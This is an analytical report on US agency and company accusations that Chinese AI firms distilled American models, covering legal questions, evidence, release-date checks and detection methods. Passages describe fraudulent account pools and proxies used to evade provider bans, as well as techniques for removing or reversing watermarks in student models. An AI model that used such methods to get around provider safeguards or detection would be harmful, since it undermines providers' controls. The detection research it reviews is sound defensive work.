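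The theft argument does not apply to one case in the September advisory. The agencies say the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the model's Apache 2.0 licence as flexible. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

The model also displays its full chain of reasoning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so OpenAI lacks the best ground for a trade secret claim. Moonshot would have needed no account, because it could run the model on its own machines. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access once it has released a model this way. It attached a usage policy to the licence, and a company that used the model through someone else's hosted service might have broken that service's rules, but breaking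 either would not make the distillation theft.

The gpt-oss-20b example does not weaken the separate allegations about closed models. According to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*, the agencies allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable to help train Kimi K3 and used data generated by GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. But a foreign official who reads the advisory as a list of thefts would be wrong about at least one entry, gpt-oss-20b. The agencies may have included it only to describe how Moonshot builds its models, in which case the description mixes permitted and forbidden sources.

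### Chat logs bought from third parties

Tom's Hardware describes a way to distill a model without fraudulent accounts. Some services that give customers access to Western models record the conversations, and foreign developers have bought these records and trained on them. The people who typed the questions were legitimate users, and the developers never connected to the American company's servers.

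The CFAA seems a poor fit for the buyer, who never accessed the provider's computers. The seller may have breached its agreement with the American provider by passing on the logs, and the provider might sue a buyer who knowingly encouraged that breach. A trade secret claim would have to treat the conversations as secret even though the provider had already delivered them to ordinary customers. Those customers may have the stronger complaint, because their conversations can contain personal or business information. In a country with a data protection law, the regulator could investigate the sale without deciding who owns a model's answers.

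### American companies that learn from others

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company said in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that it had trained the model from scratch. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that the company also used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other methods, to generate synthetic training data. According to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*, open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 helped to make some of the early post-training data. The company said its next model would use only its own post-training data.

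Thinking Machines disclosed what it had done, and Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use. The case is therefore one of licensed distillation of an open-weight model. It shows that an American developer can regard another company's model as an ordinary source of training data, but not that Americans do what the US agencies accuse Chinese firms of doing.

The agencies allege that Moonshot built its Kimi models with millions of exchanges taken from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. If that is true of Kimi K2.5, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Tishler considers a similar hypothetical, in which a start-up builds on an open model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled another company's model in violation of its terms. US trade secret law can cover someone who "knew or had reason to know" that others had acquired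 a secret improperly. Lawmakers wrote that rule for secrets that pass between identifiable people and companies, and Tishler finds it far from obvious how the rule applies to weights that anyone can download.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a closer parallel to the Chinese firms. During the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in 2026, Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he said that AI companies generally distil one another. OpenAI's terms restrict such use, so his evidence supports at least the claim that the practice is common in the United States. Yet the September advisory treats xAI only as a victim, listing its Grok models among those that DeepSeek distilled. The available accounts of Musk's testimony do not mention fraudulent accounts, which would be the relevant difference.

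The American laboratories have also trained on other people's writing without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, partly because the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their works. A distiller could make the same argument about training on Claude's answers, and would face a weaker claim, since copyright clearly protects books but probably does not protect the answers.

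However, the judge refused to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The ruling therefore separated what a developer learns from how it obtains the material. Applying that distinction to distillation would protect the training but leave the use of false accounts open to legal action.

Sokhansanj argues that leading laboratories have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and human knowledge more broadly, and that giving them broad rights against others who learn from their models would concentrate the industry further. That is a good reason not to create a new property right, but it does not justify using a false identity.

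### Beijing's reply and the July open letter

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide, including American ones, commonly use. A spokesperson said the US claims were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

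The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique, and the US agencies agree. The claim that Washington lacks any legal basis goes too far, since contract law and the CFAA may provide one. The neutrality of the technique also doesn't rebut the accusation about false accounts.

Many American companies also wanted the government to leave the technique alone. An open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral. By early August it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter while opposing a possible ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026).

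In the version that Microsoft published, the signatories describe distillation as part of a tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them, but say that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". They want targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts, not sweeping restrictions on useful techniques. The passage does not use the word "theft" or specify which efforts are unlawful, so companies that disagree on that question could all sign it. OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models, joined the signatories later.

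Several signatories have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and Black Forest Labs distils its own premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. But the signatories' position is close to that of the US agencies, and in practice the two sides disagree over which remedies to use and how widely to apply them.

### What another government would have to decide

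A foreign ministry that receives an American complaint about theft has to ask whether anyone has broken its own country's law, and the answer differs between the four acts. Breaking in to steal weights is already a crime in most countries, and their police can assist a US investigation. Governments generally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, so a breach of Anthropic's terms would not be enough. Using fraudulent accounts can be a crime. If a reseller in their territory used stolen identities or payment cards, local prosecutors could act against it for fraud, whether or not they believe that anyone stole a model.

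The property question may also have a different answer abroad. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protected works that a computer generates without a human author, which US copyright does not. It might be hard to decide, though, whether the AI company or the customer who wrote the prompt owned them. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on a European intellectual property blog, asks whether distillation is simply healthy competition and considers it under EU trade secrets and digital markets law. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive allows people to observe, study and test a publicly available product, unless they have a valid duty not to acquire the secret that way. A European court would therefore look closely at whether the distiller had accepted the American company's terms and whether those terms were enforceable.

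Whether distillation counts as theft matters most to governments and businesses that already run Chinese models. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets against acquisition by dishonest commercial practices, including acquisition by third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that such practices were involved. If courts ever accept that a distilled model contains a trade secret, a company that adopted it after an official warning would find it harder to claim it did not know. If the model's developer only broke a contract or used a false account, users are unlikely to be liable for downloading the model.

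A government can help the United States investigate account fraud without agreeing that distillation is theft. A US embassy seeking that help would do better to identify an intermediary, an account and an offence under local law than to ask the government to call distillation theft. If the embassy asks the government to treat the models themselves as stolen goods, the embassy must explain who owned what the Chinese firms took, a question American courts have not decided.

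## The evidence that companies and US agencies have published

The American companies that own the models have published most of the figures in this dispute. They have records of who queried their models, but have released only their conclusions and a few examples. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have added claims about which Chinese models benefited. Reuters has separately searched Chinese papers, patents and official documents, many of which are publicly available.

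### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and use of software tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision |
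| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; use and coordination of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says it detected this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap, but outsiders cannot see the traffic to check the comparison.

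DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, but their number is a poor guide to their value. The Shanghai researchers changed a model's behaviour noticeably with 10,750 examples, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 14 times as many. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a marking scheme and asked it to grade work, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It says others asked Claude to reword questions about dissidents or party leaders so that they would pass censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A developer only testing its models might also ask Claude to grade them, but it would have less use for the reworded questions.

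Anthropic's February post includes one example prompt, which approximates prompts the company had seen many times. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might send such a request, but Anthropic argues that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Readers cannot verify that pattern because Anthropic did not publish the set of prompts or a count of the variations.

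In June, the company made a larger accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the two parties on the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Standard. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

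Over those 45 days, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day, which is what one busy employee might make. Most of the accounts may not have looked suspicious individually, so the accusation depends on the evidence that connected them.

It is also unclear whether the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted were all distillation requests or included requests from unrelated customers. In February it described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of traffic, but it did not explain how it separated them.

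Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable models. This is consistent with the US government's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Other companies can search their own records for the reasoning-extraction prompt that Anthropic published.

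### Google and OpenAI

In February, Google disclosed a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, which Lawfare cited alongside the claims of Anthropic and OpenAI. That is less than 1 per cent of the size Anthropic gave for MiniMax's campaign. The comparison is rough, since a "query" to Gemini and an "exchange" with Claude may be different units, and a single exchange can be a one-line answer or a long piece of code. The number of queries also does not show whether anyone trained a model on the replies.

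OpenAI's accusations are older but contain fewer figures. Early in 2025 it said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its technology, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. TechInformed reported that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI complained in a memo to the House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get past its restrictions and systematically harvest model outputs. Neither report on the memo gives a number of accounts or queries to compare with Anthropic's.

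On 30 September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of extracting protected reasoning. Anthropic made a similar accusation in February, when it reported that Moonshot had moved on to trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The similarity lends both accusations some support because the two companies run separate systems, but the support would be stronger if they had published records that a third party could compare. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it did not name the partners.

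### The laboratories' own interests

The laboratories are the main sources of evidence in this dispute and also stand to gain from it. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to emphasise evidence in favour of them. In its February post it used its findings to defend those controls. It argued that people who do not know about distillation wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed, and that restricting chips would also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips.

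By the end of June Anthropic was asking the US government for protection against Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and connected the dispute with Anthropic's planned public share sale. The sale makes Anthropic's claim somewhat more believable because it gives the company a reason not to exaggerate. Investors who read that a rival ran almost 25,000 false accounts for six weeks may doubt whether Anthropic can protect its lead.

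OpenAI has also raised distillation in a commercial dispute with an American rival. When it announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought, it mentioned Musk's admission that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the leading American companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over training data. Those lawsuits may reduce sympathy for the companies, but they don't affect whether the companies' records are accurate.

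### What the agencies allege about each firm

In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say the six firms together have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. The table lists the agencies' allegations against each firm. The source for the Z.AI entry is Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

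| Firm | Period | American models | What the firm is said to have improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries: four Claude, five GPT, two Gemini, Grok 4 | R1 and V3: legal tasks, question answering, writing, multi-step tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries: six Claude, including Fable 5; seven GPT; four Gemini; one Grok | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
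| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models: software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three versions of Gemini | M2: step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT-5 models | Step 4: coding and multi-step tasks |
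| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies give a separate total for Z.AI, billions of tokens from its two American sources. They do not break down the rest of the overall total by firm, whereas Anthropic did so for its 16 million exchanges. The agencies describe distillation by Alibaba in late 2025, several months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter, so both accusations may be true, but neither confirms the other.

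In the MiniMax entry, the agencies allege that the firm's staff collected training data and also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write, analyse and improve MiniMax's own software. Using an assistant to write code is distillation only if the developer then trains a model on the results, but either way it would break Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

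The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" is small compared with pretraining and closer to the scale of post-training. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 14.8 trillion tokens for pretraining. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the firms' development work. The token count alone cannot establish that, because it does not show how many of the answers the firms kept or how much of their progress came from other data and methods.

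### Checking the advisory against public facts

Some entries in the lists of models do not fit the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7, the first model on DeepSeek's list, until February 2025. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled the listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

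The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek issued during 2025. That would explain how Claude 3.7 could have contributed, but not how Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have, since it appeared after the stated period had ended. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The firm released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed sources, in November. The agencies may again have meant a later version.

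The names also contain mistakes. OpenAI has not sold models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", and the agencies probably meant the small versions of GPT-4.1. Moonshot's 18 entries include both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which is Google's nickname for the same model. These mistakes suggest that someone compiled the lists hastily, perhaps from several sources with different naming habits, but they don't show that distillation did not happen. A foreign agency that made the same comparison would have reason to ask for the underlying records.

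The agencies are right that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of acquiring data, but DeepSeek had already said as much. In its technical report, it multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said the total covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, including those on data. DeepSeek did not say that it had acquired data by distilling American models, which is the agencies' underlying accusation. SecureWorld notes that the agencies used DeepSeek's own figure against it without offering an independent estimate of the cost.

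### What the agencies left out

The part of the advisory that names the six firms includes no query logs, account records or sample exchanges, and the agencies do not explain there how they know that particular answers went into a particular Chinese model. The American companies' records do not show this, so the claim that StepFun used its data for Step 4 must also rest on something else, such as intelligence from inside the company, StepFun's own publications or an inference from the timing. The agencies do not say which, and some would be more reliable than others.

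The advisory comes closest to describing a method in its list of warning signs for American providers. According to Help Net Security, these include round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. SecureWorld adds that some accounts sent thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The signs help a provider decide which accounts to investigate, though a large, legitimate business customer might show several of them. They do not help readers check the accusations against the six firms.

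Some passages of the advisory also repeat what Anthropic had already published. The agencies report, as Anthropic's February post did, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked models to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer. According to CyberScoop, the advisory says Moonshot sought skills including multi-step reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision, all of which Anthropic had also listed.

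It is not clear that the advisory independently confirms these points. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have examined its records and found them convincing, or they may have copied its conclusions. The entries on StepFun and Z.AI, and the detailed lists of GPT, Gemini and Grok models, go beyond the February post. These claims are the agencies' main contribution, but they also have the least public evidence to support them.

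The accused firms have not supplied evidence of their own. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, The Next Web reported. The companies' training records could resolve much of the dispute, but no outsider has examined them. DeepSeek's earlier statement that it did not intentionally train V3 on synthetic data from OpenAI is as difficult to verify as the accusation.

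### The Reuters document review

The Reuters review, published in November 2026 and carried by The Straits Times, covered more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and official policies. Unlike the companies' and agencies' evidence, much of this material comes from the people who distilled the models, and readers can check the papers themselves. One example is the o1 experiment in Shanghai, whose published account gives the number of answers and names the American models and the Chinese student model.

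Another example is a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. They used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on those plans to organise such work. Reuters also found companies that had developed software to collect answers automatically, and specialist workers who prepared the material for training.

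Reuters also found that in January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published policies on AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supported model training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. None of the government documents that Reuters reviewed told companies to distil American models. A ministry that wants smaller and cheaper models in factories would recommend distillation whether the teacher model was American or Chinese.

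Most of what Reuters describes is ordinary distillation. The researchers named the American models they had used and published their results, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought they were hiding a theft. Some of the work may still have broken an American company's terms of service, depending on whether the new model competed with the old one and whether an exception applied. Reuters does not mention false accounts or proxies in its published examples, and that is the conduct the US agencies condemn most strongly.

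The examples also provide little evidence about the six accused firms. Alibaba is the only one whose papers Reuters describes, and that paper, from April 2025, concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. The paper shows that Alibaba's researchers knew how to train Qwen models on output from American models and were willing to publish the fact, but not that they later trained on Claude's output or used false accounts.

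Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed. In recent months some have asked Beijing's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from the organised collection of their output for training, according to one person familiar with the discussions. Reuters did not report an answer, and the regulator did not respond to Reuters' questions.

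## From suspicious accounts to a named company and a government

American providers start from records of unusual traffic. The September accusation was that named Chinese companies had trained particular models on American models' answers, likely with Beijing's knowledge. Attribution means judging that a particular person, company or state is responsible for an act. An investigator has to make eight findings to get from the traffic to the accusation, and ordinary behaviour can often produce the same evidence.

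| Finding | Evidence that would support it | Innocent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual traffic | Round-the-clock use; new subscriptions that reach their limits at once | An ordinary business automating its work |
| Coordinated accounts | Shared payment details, network addresses or prompts | A reseller with many unrelated customers |
| One operator | Billing, login and contact details that lead to a person or firm | A go-between with no interest in training models |
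| A company behind the operator | Details matching its staff; prompts about its unreleased products | Employees using Claude to write code |
| Use in training | Training files, a witness, or a trace in the finished model | Comparison with a rival model; machine-written text from the web |
| A particular model | Lists and dates of training data | Another version, or research that never reached a product |
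| A gain in capability | The same model trained with and without the answers | Better design, data or reinforcement learning |
| State knowledge | Official correspondence, intercepted messages, a witness | General awareness that developers use the technique |

Each finding adds uncertainty. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each of the first seven findings, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all seven are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. Direct evidence can establish several findings at once. For example, a message from inside a company describing its training data would establish the operator, the company and the use in training. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree. A reader can likewise be more confident in some parts of the September advisory than in others.

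### Accounts and the people behind them

Anthropic's February figures, which Lawfare repeated, work out at about 670 exchanges per account. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, which is less conspicuous than the 26 or so in the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. But use may have varied widely between accounts. If 1 per cent of the accounts had made half the exchanges, each of those 240 accounts would have made about 33,000, and the remaining accounts about 340 each. A provider could spot the busiest accounts by volume alone, but it would have to connect the others to each other to find them.

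Help Net Security reports that the agencies told providers to look for an abnormal ratio of subscription use to API use, and for sudden changes in the data that identify a user. The ratio matters because a subscription has a fixed price up to a usage limit, whereas API customers usually pay by the token. A developer that wants many answers cheaply can therefore buy a pool of subscriptions and spread its requests across them.

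Pools of accounts can also serve people who are not training models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get customers in China past the American companies' regional bans. A programmer at a Chinese company who wants Claude's help needs such a service as much as a laboratory collecting training data does. If a station had thousands of programmers as customers, the American provider would see false names, shared addresses, no idle hours and many coding questions. Coding is also one of the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought.

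The questions an account asks are better evidence of copying. Programmers ask about their own projects, paste in error messages and return when a fix fails. Software that collects training data is more likely to send thousands of variations of one request and move on once it has an answer. Anthropic described such repetition in February. The company could strengthen its case by publishing how often the accounts asked follow-up questions, which would reveal little about its defences.

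To link a pool of accounts to a company, a provider must identify the customer behind the proxy. Anthropic said in its February post that it had attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, infrastructure indicators and metadata, the information that travels with each request. It said the metadata had led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the best evidence any company has described for identifying the customer, because an unrelated reseller would have little reason to send Moonshot employees' details. It is not conclusive, because a researcher may use Claude for personal programming projects, and someone inventing a customer can copy a name from a public profile. Anthropic did not publish an example of this metadata.

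The agencies say that some third-party services obscure metadata automatically and that some operators remove identifying information from their requests. A provider that relies on metadata will therefore tend to catch the firms that hid badly, and the six named firms may not be the only ones, or even the heaviest users.

Identifying the company would still not show that it had trained a model on the answers. An investigator would need the company's files, a witness or some trace in the model to show that.

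### A model that gives another company's name

The simplest way to look for a trace of copying is to ask a model who made it, since a model trained on Claude's answers may introduce itself as Claude. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 claimed at some point to come from a different organisation. StepFun's model named both OpenAI and DeepSeek. But a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, named OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from the French company Mistral named Anthropic. In *STEMMA* (2026), a test of how consistently models identify themselves, most of the wrong answers also named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

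Distillation is one possible reason a chatbot identifies itself as another company's model. Another is that the public web contains a lot of text in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT. DeepSeek acknowledged in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025 that the pages it had crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Models also make isolated mistakes about their identity. OpenAI's o4-mini once called itself Claude Instant in the tests for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025).

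A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) includes a test for identity confusion on Phi-4, a Microsoft model that the researchers describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. Phi-4 did not get the highest confusion score. Before training, a developer can also delete sentences in which the teacher model names itself, so this test is weak evidence for or against distillation.

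### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier model from the same family. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure each model's average loss per token on each answer. A higher loss means the model assigns the text a lower probability. A teacher's score is the earlier model's loss minus the suspect's, which removes the effect of text that is easy for both models to predict. The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source, because the probability of its answers rose the most between the earlier model and the suspect.

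Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models and kept the 19 that improved. For these, their method picked the right teacher from four candidates almost every time, and in one set of students the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to descend from it.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. The researchers required the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up to exceed a threshold. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the method classified 63 of 76 cases correctly (83 per cent). With an unfamiliar teacher, it classified 46 of 76 correctly (61 per cent), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they then removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5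 of 19 cases.

The test also requires access to the teacher model's reasoning. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Closed providers increasingly withhold their models' reasoning, so an outside auditor would face the same problem with many of the teachers in the September advisory. The models' owners have the full reasoning and could run a stronger version of the test, but outsiders would have to trust the accuser's result.

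Rawat and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, using an older DeepSeek model for comparison. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers. R1 also showed a clear preference for characters outside the basic English set, which o1 and its successor o3 use unusually often. The researchers call these findings preliminary and insufficient for a definite conclusion. The findings give some support to OpenAI's 2025 complaint but fit the September advisory less well, because o1 is not among the twelve models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

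The same method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest as possible teachers of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Rawat and colleagues distrust that result because they had no suitable earlier model and had to use the much older GPT-2 XL. A Chinese ministry could still quote it as a counter-accusation and omit the caveat, as easily as an American official could with R1.

Two smaller laboratory studies point the same way. *Poster* (2026) trained sets of distilled and independent models and completely separated the two groups by how closely each model followed the teacher's reasoning. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which examples a model has learned from. On one dataset, the method ranked a training example above an unused one 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Neither study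 tested a commercial model whose developer was trying to hide distillation.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also mark its answers in advance. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic explains that Claude often has several equally good words to choose from, and that a secret key and the preceding few words now determine the choice instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a given text, if the text is long enough. The watermark is weaker in computer code, which leaves fewer free choices. This makes it less useful for detecting distillation, since coding is one of the skills distillers most want.

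A student that learns from marked text picks up a faint preference for the same choices, which researchers call radioactivity. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for it at Meta that needs only the suspect's answers, not its weights:

1. They give the suspect's answers to a small, unrelated model and calculate the change to its weights that would make it more likely to write them.
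2. They do the same with the teacher's marked text, once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys that the provider has never used.
3. They remove the changes that unmarked models have in common, which mostly reflect the task.
4. They rank the keys by how closely each one's remaining change points in the same direction as the suspect's.

If the suspect learned nothing from the marked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

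Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 students trained on mathematical reasoning, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for independent models. The test detected 79 per cent of the distilled students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45 per cent with the longest of the three lengths tried. The best earlier test of this kind detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Even at 45 per cent, a positive result would be strong evidence of distillation, since it would be 450 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. A negative result would mean little, because the test would miss more than half the distilled students.

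The largest student in these experiments had 8.2 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Further training on unmarked text made the watermark harder to detect. A developer that knows about the watermark can also attack it directly. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to work out the watermark's rules and reverse them in the finished student. Paraphrasing the answers before training can also remove watermarks that depend on particular words.

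*Asking Back* (2026) tested marking a teacher model's behaviour in conversation. The marks passed to student models with a relative fidelity of 89 per cent for Google's Gemma models and 81 per cent for the Allen Institute's OLMo, but only 45 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen.

Anthropic's watermark cannot have supported the September accusations. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, and is still adding the mark to earlier ones. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 by that date, and the agencies date Z.AI's use of Claude Opus 4.8 to mid-2026 at the latest. In future, a match would show that a student model had probably learned from Claude's text. It would not show who had collected the text, because the watermark does not identify the customer and marked text will also accumulate on the web. Chang and colleagues envisage an authorised third party running such a test.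 A foreign government's technical agency could do this if Anthropic gave it access.

### Whether the dates fit

A developer cannot normally distil a model that only its owner can use, so readers can check the agencies' claims against release dates without secret evidence. The table compares the dates for the most specific claims.

| Alleged student | Release | Alleged teacher | Release | Could the student have learned from it? |
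|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | As above | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 previews | February to May 2025 | Only in updated versions |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | As above | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | Only in late versions of V3 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
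| Kimi K3 | By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes, but with little time |

The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign ended in mid-2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Of the twelve models on DeepSeek's list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed when DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek's later versions explain part of the mismatch. The company updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, but released no R1 after that, so no version of R1 can have learned from GPT-5. It continued the V3 line with V3.1 on 21 August and the final V3.2 on 1 December, and V3.2 could have learned from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that reading, the agencies named the right family of models but gave the wrong end date.

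The other plausible reading is a drafting error. Someone may have combined the names of DeepSeek's two best-known products with a list of every American model it queried, for any purpose, over a longer period. Early access to a test version might explain GPT-5, which came out only weeks after mid-2025, but probably not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about three months after mid-2025. Neither reading undermines the charge that DeepSeek collected answers from American models, but both weaken the claim that R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came from the sources on the list.

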